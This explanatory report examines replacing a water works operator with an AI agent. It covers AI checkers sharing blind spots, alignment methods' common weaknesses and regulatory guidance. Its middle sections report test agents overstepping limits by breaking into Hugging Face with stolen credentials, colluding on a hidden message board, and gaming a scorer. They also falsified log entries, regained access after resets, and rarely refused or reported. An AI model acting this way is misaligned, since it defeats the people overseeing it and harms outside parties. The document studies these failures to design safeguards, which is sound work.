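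An AI checker may also be lenient towards an agent that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

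This leniency extended beyond models from the same family. To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models agreed with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All nine judge models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. A simple explanation is that a judge does not recognise mistakes it would make itself.

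Kim and colleagues found a related problem. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge gives no credit for correct answers that it mistakes for wrong ones. At the water works, a checker weaker than the agent might therefore reject good doses in the hard situations where the agent's skill is most useful.

More capable models may be more likely to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even among models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. In a coding study by Nogueira and colleagues, however, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear whether the trend applies to every kind of work.

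### A copy, another developer's model or a fixed rule

The managers at the water works could use a copy of the agent's model, a model from another developer or a rule written as ordinary software.

| Checker | Evidence on shared failures | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent's model | In coding, same-model voting achieved 27% of the improvement possible with independent failures | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
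| Another developer's model | In coding, mixed-model voting achieved 44%; as judges, leading models from different developers still shared many errors | Situations that are hard for both models |
| Fixed rule | These studies did not test one | Wrong doses within the permitted range |

Using a second model from a different developer reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In one of Chen's tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

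A bigger difference in capability reduced the correlation more, to only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But the small models were right only about 66 per cent of the time, so a plant that used one as a checker would have to deal with many mistaken refusals.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats a difference in vendor as weak evidence that two models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between the models' errors and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

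The works could measure this by running the agent in a simulator and giving the checker the wrong doses that the agent proposes. The managers need to know what share of these the checker accepts. Wrong doses invented by staff would be a weaker test, because they might not include the mistakes that the agent makes and the checker accepts.

A fixed rule, such as the gate's range check, fails differently from either model because it cannot distinguish good doses from bad ones within the permitted range. An AI checker could be useful for those doses, but it should supplement the rule and never be able to overrule it.

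Giving the checker its own chlorine analyser may make it more independent than changing its model would. Shared instructions also limit independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of models still judges the work against a specification that the models did not write and cannot question. If an engineer gives the agent and the checker the same wrong target, both will follow it correctly and agree on a harmful dose.

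An AI checker should count as a second party only if the agent cannot control it, it has its own source of information, and tests show that it catches most of the agent's actual mistakes. Even then, the checker and the agent could deliberately cooperate, which is a separate danger.

### Votes and vetoes

Much of the research on groups of models uses majority votes, which can be less accurate than the best single model. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14 per cent of the questions.

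A plant with a safe fallback can let a dose go ahead only if the agent and the checker agree, and otherwise hold the previous dose or ask an operator. It then does not have to find out which model is right. Engineers have long used this approach with ordinary software. Knight and Leveson describe how two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the aircraft land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

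Based on the earlier figures for routine and hard situations, each model is wrong in 1.1 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 per cent, so exactly one is wrong in about 1.8 per cent. At 60 proposals an hour, operators would have to settle roughly one disagreement an hour, which is manageable. A veto would catch every case in which only one model was wrong.

A second model that checks an agent's choice of dose would still miss the cases in which both chose the same wrong dose, and these can be the most dangerous. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that all three models in a group agreed on many of the high-risk errors. Operators who see only that the agent and the checker agree would have no reason to recheck the dose.

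### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Two models from different developers can also fail together because the developers used the same methods to make them behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven such methods:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
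- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty, then alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** people split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train a stronger model on the combined results.

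Dung and Mai considered seven conditions under which a method might fail. The table lists the methods they marked as vulnerable to each.

| Condition | Vulnerable methods |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
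| Models learn early to feign agreement with human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI models collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
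| Training for safe behaviour generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three methods that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three provides much less protection than three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition could make both fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

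The table can help researchers decide which shared causes to test first, but it cannot give the probability of joint failure. Each condition in the table is like a hard case in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but calculating that probability with the model also requires the share of cases that are hard and the chance of failure in each. Two methods may both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability yet fail at different points. Counting weaknesses also gives a rare condition the same weight as a common one.

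The entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to feigned agreement or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting these would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four. They also left out monitoring, so their results cannot be used to determine whether an AI checker, a policy gate or an interlock would fail under the same conditions.

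### Replacing one of two human readers

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on replacing a second person with AI. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), with further discussion if necessary. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI software gave each scan a risk score and provided decision support to the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. Most scans in the AI-supported group therefore had one human reader instead of two.

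*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. A later analysis, reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

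Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so finding more does not show that the system misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than double reading. The result supports the claim that replacing most second readings did no harm, but not a firm claim that AI support prevented interval cancers.

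One possible reason for the good result is that people and AI miss different cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* looked back at 46 interval cancers that radiologists had not caught at screening. An AI model correctly located 16 of them (35 per cent) and missed or misplaced the other 30, though some of the cancers may not have been visible. A human and an AI are therefore not fully independent, but the AI can catch some of what the human misses.

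The trial supports pairing a person with an AI model when their errors differ, but its results may not carry over to a control room, for several reasons:

- **Frequency:** radiologists find about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. In the earlier example, the water works' operators would see one harmful proposal in about 5.3 million. The trial cannot show whether people stay alert for something so rare.
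- **Feedback:** further tests and later diagnoses show whether a reading was right. The works may never learn that a slightly wrong dose was wrong.
- **Time:** a mammogram does not change while radiologists discuss it, but the water keeps flowing while operators consider a dose.
- **Effects of a mistake:** one wrong reading affects one patient, whereas one wrong dose can affect a whole town and also change the readings on which the next dose depends.
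- **The AI's role:** the screening software assesses an image from a separate machine. The agent at the works proposes an action, and the operator has to judge its choice.

When people see the AI's opinion may also matter. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a scan for discussion even if neither had flagged it. This protects the human judgements from the AI's influence, as does having operators choose a dose before they see the agent's, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

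A company that runs several waterworks could test such arrangements much as MASAI did. It could randomly assign simulated proposals, including errors the agent has made, either to pairs of operators or to one operator with an AI checker, and count how many harmful doses the operators accept under each arrangement.

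## How an AI agent differs from a human operator

An AI agent that takes over an operator's job at the water works also takes over rules that managers wrote for people. Two-person approval, divided duties, licences and audits rest on assumptions that few rulebooks state, because they are true of nearly everyone:

- **Collusion is risky.** Anyone who is invited into a plot may report it.
- **Punishment deters.** People avoid acts that could cost them their job or their freedom.
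- **Identity lasts.** One person has one name and one record, today and next year.
- **Effort limits misuse.** People get tired or bored of looking for a way around a rule.
- **A licence predicts conduct.** Someone with training and experience will probably act sensibly in an emergency that nobody rehearsed.
- **People recognise an order.** An operator knows that a sentence in a delivery note does not come from the shift supervisor.
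- **People can refuse.** An operator who receives a dangerous order can say no and raise the alarm.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Much of the evidence about agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability.

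OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It also gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, about 1,300 agents' records, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two reports give this sequence:

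- **May:** Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in a service that supplies them with software.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to similar activity. The on-call team advises that the test can continue.
- **5–7 July:** After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of the service. It replaces the service, closes the gaps it knows about and restarts the tests.
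- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board in the replacement.
- **11–13 July:** About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face. They run commands on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **19–20 July:** An alert at OpenAI leads staff to link the intrusion to the company's own agents.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Judging by their written reasoning, most agents joined the attack to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

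OpenAI had separated the agents' computers, but the agents all got software from the same service, where one could read what another had left. The service was a shared cause of failure, like the single chlorine analyser, but unlike an analyser, agents can search for new connections. Replacing the service did not restore the separation, because agents had found another way to communicate by the day after the tests restarted. Before the water works treats two agents as separate parties, it should list every system that both can write to and read, including maintenance notes and error logs.

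The breach does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Some had enough computing budget to work for days. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could cut the tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent. That is the company's own figure, and even a hundredfold reduction may leave some attempts among tens of thousands of agents. The agents also had no machinery to control, so the case provides no evidence on whether they would endanger people.

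OpenAI chose the dates of the outside investigation and could remove confidential details. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, and caught those agents making mistakes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

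### Recruits that do not report

A human plot becomes harder to hide as it grows. If each recruit independently reports it with probability *r*, then:

chance that a plot with *n* recruits stays secret = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* at 0.1, a plot stays secret 90 per cent of the time if it needs one recruit and 35 per cent of the time if it needs ten.

The agents at OpenAI faced almost no such risk from one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had been even 1 per cent likely to report, about 12 would have done so.

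The formula assumes that recruits decide independently, but copies of one model do not. Asking a thousand copies to join a plot is more like asking one employee a thousand times than asking a thousand different employees. A company's 1,200 agents can also easily share a blind spot that 1,200 human employees would be unlikely to have in common.

The agents may have stayed silent partly because the test gave them no obvious way to reach a person. Some noted this in their reasoning but did not look for a way. Others treated reporting as outside their task, or reported a problem to the message board itself. The water works could give each agent a simple tool that sends a warning straight to the operators. Neither investigation tested whether such a tool would have helped, so the works would have to test it, for example by sending the checking agent fake requests to overlook a bad dose and counting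 how often it reports them.

Refusals were also rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People copy their peers too, but 700 employees with different backgrounds would very probably include a few who objected.

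When one agent objected to another's plan, the objection sometimes worked. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first agent complied. The objecting agent appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, which makes its choice of what to object to on ethical grounds odd. An engineer cannot assign a reliable probability to this kind of restraint, so it should get no more credit in the safety case than the agent's own checks on its doses.

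### Agents with little to lose

Punishment deters a person who has something to lose. In the simplest model, someone who could gain *G* from a forbidden act, with a probability *p* of being caught and a loss *L* if caught, holds back when:

*p* × *L* > *G*

An agent has no salary, reputation or freedom to lose. In the ExploitGym test, the nearest equivalent was failing the task. Coordinating agents looked for others with less to lose, because they had little budget left or appeared to have spoiled their chances already, and asked them to try experiments that would probably end their run. Several agreed. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath".

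Agents did respond to penalties they expected. They had worked out how to produce the proof for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. They held back because they had inferred from a research paper that the scorer would read their records and reject a proof obtained the wrong way, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. Expecting an inspection prevented the easiest form of cheating, but it also led agents to spend days researching how to falsify their records. The threat of an audit may have the same two effects at a plant.

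Training is the closest substitute for punishment, because it can make an unwanted action less likely, but it works only on behaviour that the grader detects. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating. Cheating became more common as that training went on. An agent that learns from approved doses could similarly learn to propose whatever operators tend to approve, including doses that are slightly wrong.

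The threat of punishment still works on the people around the agent. A manager accountable for a town's water supply has a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow, as long as "the AI did it" is not an accepted excuse.

### Copies, successors and borrowed names

A rule that two people must agree works only if the two names belong to different people. Software can copy an agent, restart it or run it under another name. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. The plan would have continued even if someone had stopped the first agent at that point.

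Agents on the board chose their own names, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted as another and triggered an unintended action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who had created that agent or given it authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

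The system that runs the agents should therefore assign their identities. It can record each copy's model version and instructions, along with the chain of delegation that the gate already checks.

A human operator's lasting record is harder to replace, because an operator who has worked safely for ten years remains the same person, while a vendor can change the model behind an agent's account overnight. The works should treat a new model version as a new employee, even if the account keeps its name and history.

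### Searching without getting bored

Many safeguards work partly because getting round them is tedious. Suppose each attempt to find a gap in the access controls has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of finding one in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a technician who gives up after 20 attempts succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time, and an agent that makes 10,000 attempts succeeds about 63 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a searcher may learn from earlier failures or repeat them, but the difference in scale is realistic.

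OpenAI found this pattern in the breach. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. The same persistence helps an agent trace an intermittent sensor fault, so removing it altogether would make the agent worse at its job.

Boredom discourages a human operator from endlessly repeating a refused request, and a limit on attempts can restrain an agent in the same way. The gate at the water works could suspend the agent after three refused requests and call an operator, while the fallback controller holds the dose. Managers should also avoid setting goals that the agent cannot reach by permitted means. An agent told to keep the chlorine reading at exactly 0.5 mg/L has an impossible task if the analyser is broken, and it needs an acceptable way to report that.

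### Orders from strangers

The forged delivery note in the earlier example worked because the agent treated a supplier's text as an instruction. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions came from other agents. OpenAI's task description instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, but many carried out assignments from agents that had no authority over them. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams in some settings, which may explain this behaviour, but the investigators did not test that explanation.

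Agents also disagreed about what counted as permission. In one case, an agent announced a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

People fall for forged orders too, but most know that a stranger's note carries less authority than a supervisor's order. A language model receives both as text, and no training method yet makes it distinguish them reliably, so the distinction has to be enforced outside the model. The works should accept changes to the dosing rules, as well as approvals of unusual doses, only through the operators' own logins.

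### What a licence can certify

A licence certifies that a person has passed certain tests, and an employer infers from it that the person can probably also handle situations the tests didn't cover. For example, a pilot who has practised engine failures in a simulator will probably cope with a slightly different failure in the air. This inference depends on people having broadly similar common sense and behaving in the cockpit much as they do in the simulator.

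The inference is weaker for an AI model, because its behaviour can change greatly with its instructions and the software around it. In OpenAI's experiments, varying these changed the rate of break-ins more than a hundredfold. A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration: the model version, its instructions, its tools and the limits on them.

Aviation already has a rule of this kind. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes how Europe approves certain small jets for single-pilot operations (SiPOs). The approval covers the cockpit equipment and layout that examiners tested, and the owner needs the authority's consent to change either significantly. A plant could certify its agent on the same terms and repeat the tests after any change.

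Agents have their clearest advantage in testing. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* cases drawn at random from real conditions, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 cases without a mistake, that limit is 0.1 per cent. A human operator who spent four minutes on each case would need 200 hours, and would learn and tire along the way. Copies of the agent can work through the cases in parallel, and engineers can repeat the whole set after every update.

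This calculation covers only the conditions in the sample, but a licence matters most in conditions outside it. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the plant as in the test. The ExploitGym agents give some reason for doubt, because they planned much of their work around the scorer they expected. A useful second test would be a trial in which the agent proposes doses for several months while operators still set them. The trial would involve real water and real sensor faults, though few emergencies.

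### What the second pilot does

Aircraft manufacturers want automation to replace a second human operator. They proposed *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step would be single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether either arrangement could be as safe as today's two-pilot crew.

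Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* how researchers mapped the way two pilots handle each part of a flight, then examined what would change with one pilot at the controls. The researchers drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other took place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 and, according to EASA, measured workload, situational awareness and decision making in normal flight and after failures.

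EASA concluded that safety equivalent to a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for the cruise proposal with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it takes the idea further. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking as risks that today's technology could not adequately reduce.

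Incapacitation is the best-documented of these. In US data for 1980 to 1989, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter aircraft and their flights differ from airliners in other ways too, but the comparison is consistent with a second pilot preventing deaths by taking over.

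Sudden collapse is very rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Subtle incapacitation seems far more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Researchers considered detecting incapacitation with wearable sensors, cameras and a switch that the pilot must press at intervals, but the sensors and cameras do not yet perform well enough. A second pilot can detect it without special equipment.

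Waking the second pilot takes time. Airline pilots may now nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight, whereas the proposed rest would last 120 to 150 minutes. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In the simulator, crews found it hard to work as a team again when the rest period ended unexpectedly. The experiment did not find that sleepiness made their flying worse, but few pilots took part.

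The study leaves open whether better automation could do the job. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups before it reconsiders single-pilot operations.

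The study looked at human pilots and cockpit automation, not AI agents, but a plant also needs someone to do the second pilot's least visible job, which is to notice when the pilot or agent in control is still acting but no longer functioning properly. An agent does not fall asleep, but after a bad update it might keep issuing plausible doses that are slightly wrong. Operators who have watched the plant for years may notice the error before any limit trips. If the plant removes the last of these operators, it needs another way to detect a gradual decline in the agent's performance, such as regular laboratory tests of the water.

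### Where agents do better than people

The comparison so far favours people partly because it describes them at their best. Human insiders also defeat two-person rules. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit so that he could not intervene, then deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. More often, these rules fail because colleagues share passwords or sign for checks they did not make. An agent should be compared with operators as they actually perform, including when they are tired at the end of a night shift.

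Fatigue, drowsiness and physical needs, which took up much of the EASA study, do not affect software. An agent can compare every reading with every order as steadily at 3 a.m. as at noon, so it is better suited than a person to watching for errors as rare as the harmful doses in the earlier example.

Agents also leave far better records. Investigators cannot read a human conspirator's thoughts, but Wijk and colleagues could read the written reasoning of more than a thousand agents and reconstruct the main events in six days at OpenAI's offices. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of these records, about 7 per cent, though all the cases found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered entries in the records OpenAI gave them. These may be different logs. Either way, the case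 supports the rule that an agent must not have write access to its own log.

A company can in principle shut down every copy of an agent with one command, and a deleted copy, unlike a dismissed operator, cannot hold a grudge or take secrets to a competitor. But the command reaches only the copies the company has on its list. OpenAI stopped the running tests soon after the alert of 19 July and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July. Staff then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Shutting down every copy would be much easier for a plant with one agent and one account.

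Resetting an agent clears its memory but not the notes, accounts and programs it has left elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. A reset also leaves the model's training unchanged, so the agent may do the same thing again in the same circumstances. To return the water works to a known state, staff would have to restore everything the agent could write to, including the dosing rules and schedules, from a copy the agent could not reach.

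### Which safeguards gain and which lose

Replacing an operator with an agent affects each safeguard differently, depending on how that safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Effect of replacing a person with an agent | Condition or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock and physical limits | About as strong | The agent has no path to their settings |
| Narrow permissions | Stronger against simple errors, weaker against a long search | Limit refused attempts as well as permissions |
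| Logs and audit | Stronger | Keep the log where the agent cannot write |
| Testing before service | Stronger for common conditions | Repeat after every change to the configuration |
| Approval by a second agent | Much weaker than a second person | Treat agents under common control as one party |
| Deterrence and reputation | Very weak | Hold managers responsible and block the act itself |
| Rules that are merely tedious to evade | Very weak | Replace them with rules that software enforces |

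When an AI agent replaces a human operator, safeguards that rely on conscience, fear or boredom lose most of their value, but those that block an action, or record it where the agent cannot reach the record, keep most of theirs because they do not depend on the operator's motives. After the breach, OpenAI itself drew the familiar lesson of defence in depth, that no organisation should rely on a single control.

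The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's experiments suggests that instructions and surrounding software can already do a great deal to make agents refuse and report. But a tendency that changes so much with the setting is hard to rely on in an emergency, when the setting is unusual by definition. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about better training, which some engineers might expect to make the tendency dependable.

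It may therefore be best for people and agents at the water works to check each other. A night operator can refuse an odd dose, phone a supplier or walk over to the pump. An agent can check that the operator is still answering alarms, compare any manual dose with the permitted range and call a colleague if something seems wrong. For this, the agent would need permission only to read the measurements and raise an alarm.

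## Rules and guidance for AI in critical infrastructure

The owner of the water works must obey safety laws, most of which predate AI agents, and can also follow newer, voluntary official guidance on AI. The older laws apply whatever software runs a plant. For example, the US rule that a reactor's protection system must be separate from its control system covers a learned model as much as a conventional controller. The main binding law written for AI is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for critical infrastructure do not apply yet.

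Four recent texts offer advice without creating legal duties:

- CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025.
- Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026.
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NSA is the US National Security Agency.
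- Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is a study that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned from a safety consultancy. It advises the regulator and is not ONR policy.

The "super intelligence" in the title of the ten practices means AI, not a new kind of machine. US agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" since September 2026. An executive order requires them to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

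Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, predicts that the ten practices will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The chlorine agent belongs to the control system and performs no safety function, but it probably qualifies because a wrong dose could endanger a town.

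The Act's explanatory recitals are narrower. They describe the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A lawyer could argue that an AI that chooses chlorine doses falls outside this description, in which case it would face less strict duties than an AI that monitors water pressure.

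Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely. The article does not require a person to approve each action.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Separate checks make the two judgements somewhat more independent, but both people may still rely on the same image and software. The Act has no such rule for water or electricity, even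 for decisions that affect a whole town, such as the dose of a chemical added to its water.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require them to use this method. The fixed-dose fallback controller at the water works would therefore be one way to comply.

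These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover. Systems in service by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Which decisions an AI may take

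CISA's guidance advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. The advice applies to AI the separation of control from protection, which is part of defence in depth.

At the water works, this advice clearly rules out a language model inside the interlock. The chlorine agent is a harder case because the interlock does not act on low doses, so the agent makes a safety decision whenever it lowers the dose. To follow the advice, the works would need a fixed minimum dose that the agent cannot change, or a separate alarm for low chlorine.

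The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is stricter about agents. It recommends using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude dosing a town's water. It also describes controls for "high stakes" actions, which is consistent if an agent given a low-risk task can still take a dangerous action, such as resetting a system. The guidance is mainly about office computing and refers readers to CISA's document for governance in plants. The owner of the waterworks therefore has conflicting advice, because the Australian guidance advises against using an agent for dosing and CISA's document permits it under supervision.

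Adelard takes a different approach, which reflects UK safety law. The operator of a hazardous site must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The study considers it very unlikely that engineers can build enough confidence in an AI component itself, so they have to justify the whole system around it. They can make any of three claims about a particular hazard:

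- The plant can tolerate the AI's failure.
- Other components, or people, prevent the failure from causing harm.
- Some risk remains, but the AI prevents or reduces more significant risks.

The last claim could in principle support using AI in a safety role if the AI removed more danger than it added. That is hard to reconcile with CISA's near-prohibition, although Adelard also expects AI to be ruled out for certain highly critical functions.

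Adelard also argues that safety alone does not justify using an agent. If the gate at the water works allowed only doses that were safe in all conditions, even an agent that chose doses at random could do no harm. The owner would still have to show that the agent doses better than an ordinary controller, because otherwise there is no reason to accept the added complexity.

The study sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy: providing information, giving advice, limited control and full autonomy. These levels are similar to those in the NRC's strategic plan for AI. A system with limited control can, for example, change one setting within a fixed limit without asking an operator, as the chlorine agent does behind its gate. Adelard recommends that researchers develop and try out assurance methods for the lower three levels before tackling full autonomy.

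The other nuclear publications mentioned in the study are more general. In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators issued a joint white paper on considerations for developing AI systems for nuclear use. It does not grant any licence, so applicants still have to satisfy each country's existing rules. The IAEA's 2022 survey covered the opportunities and challenges of using AI in the nuclear field.

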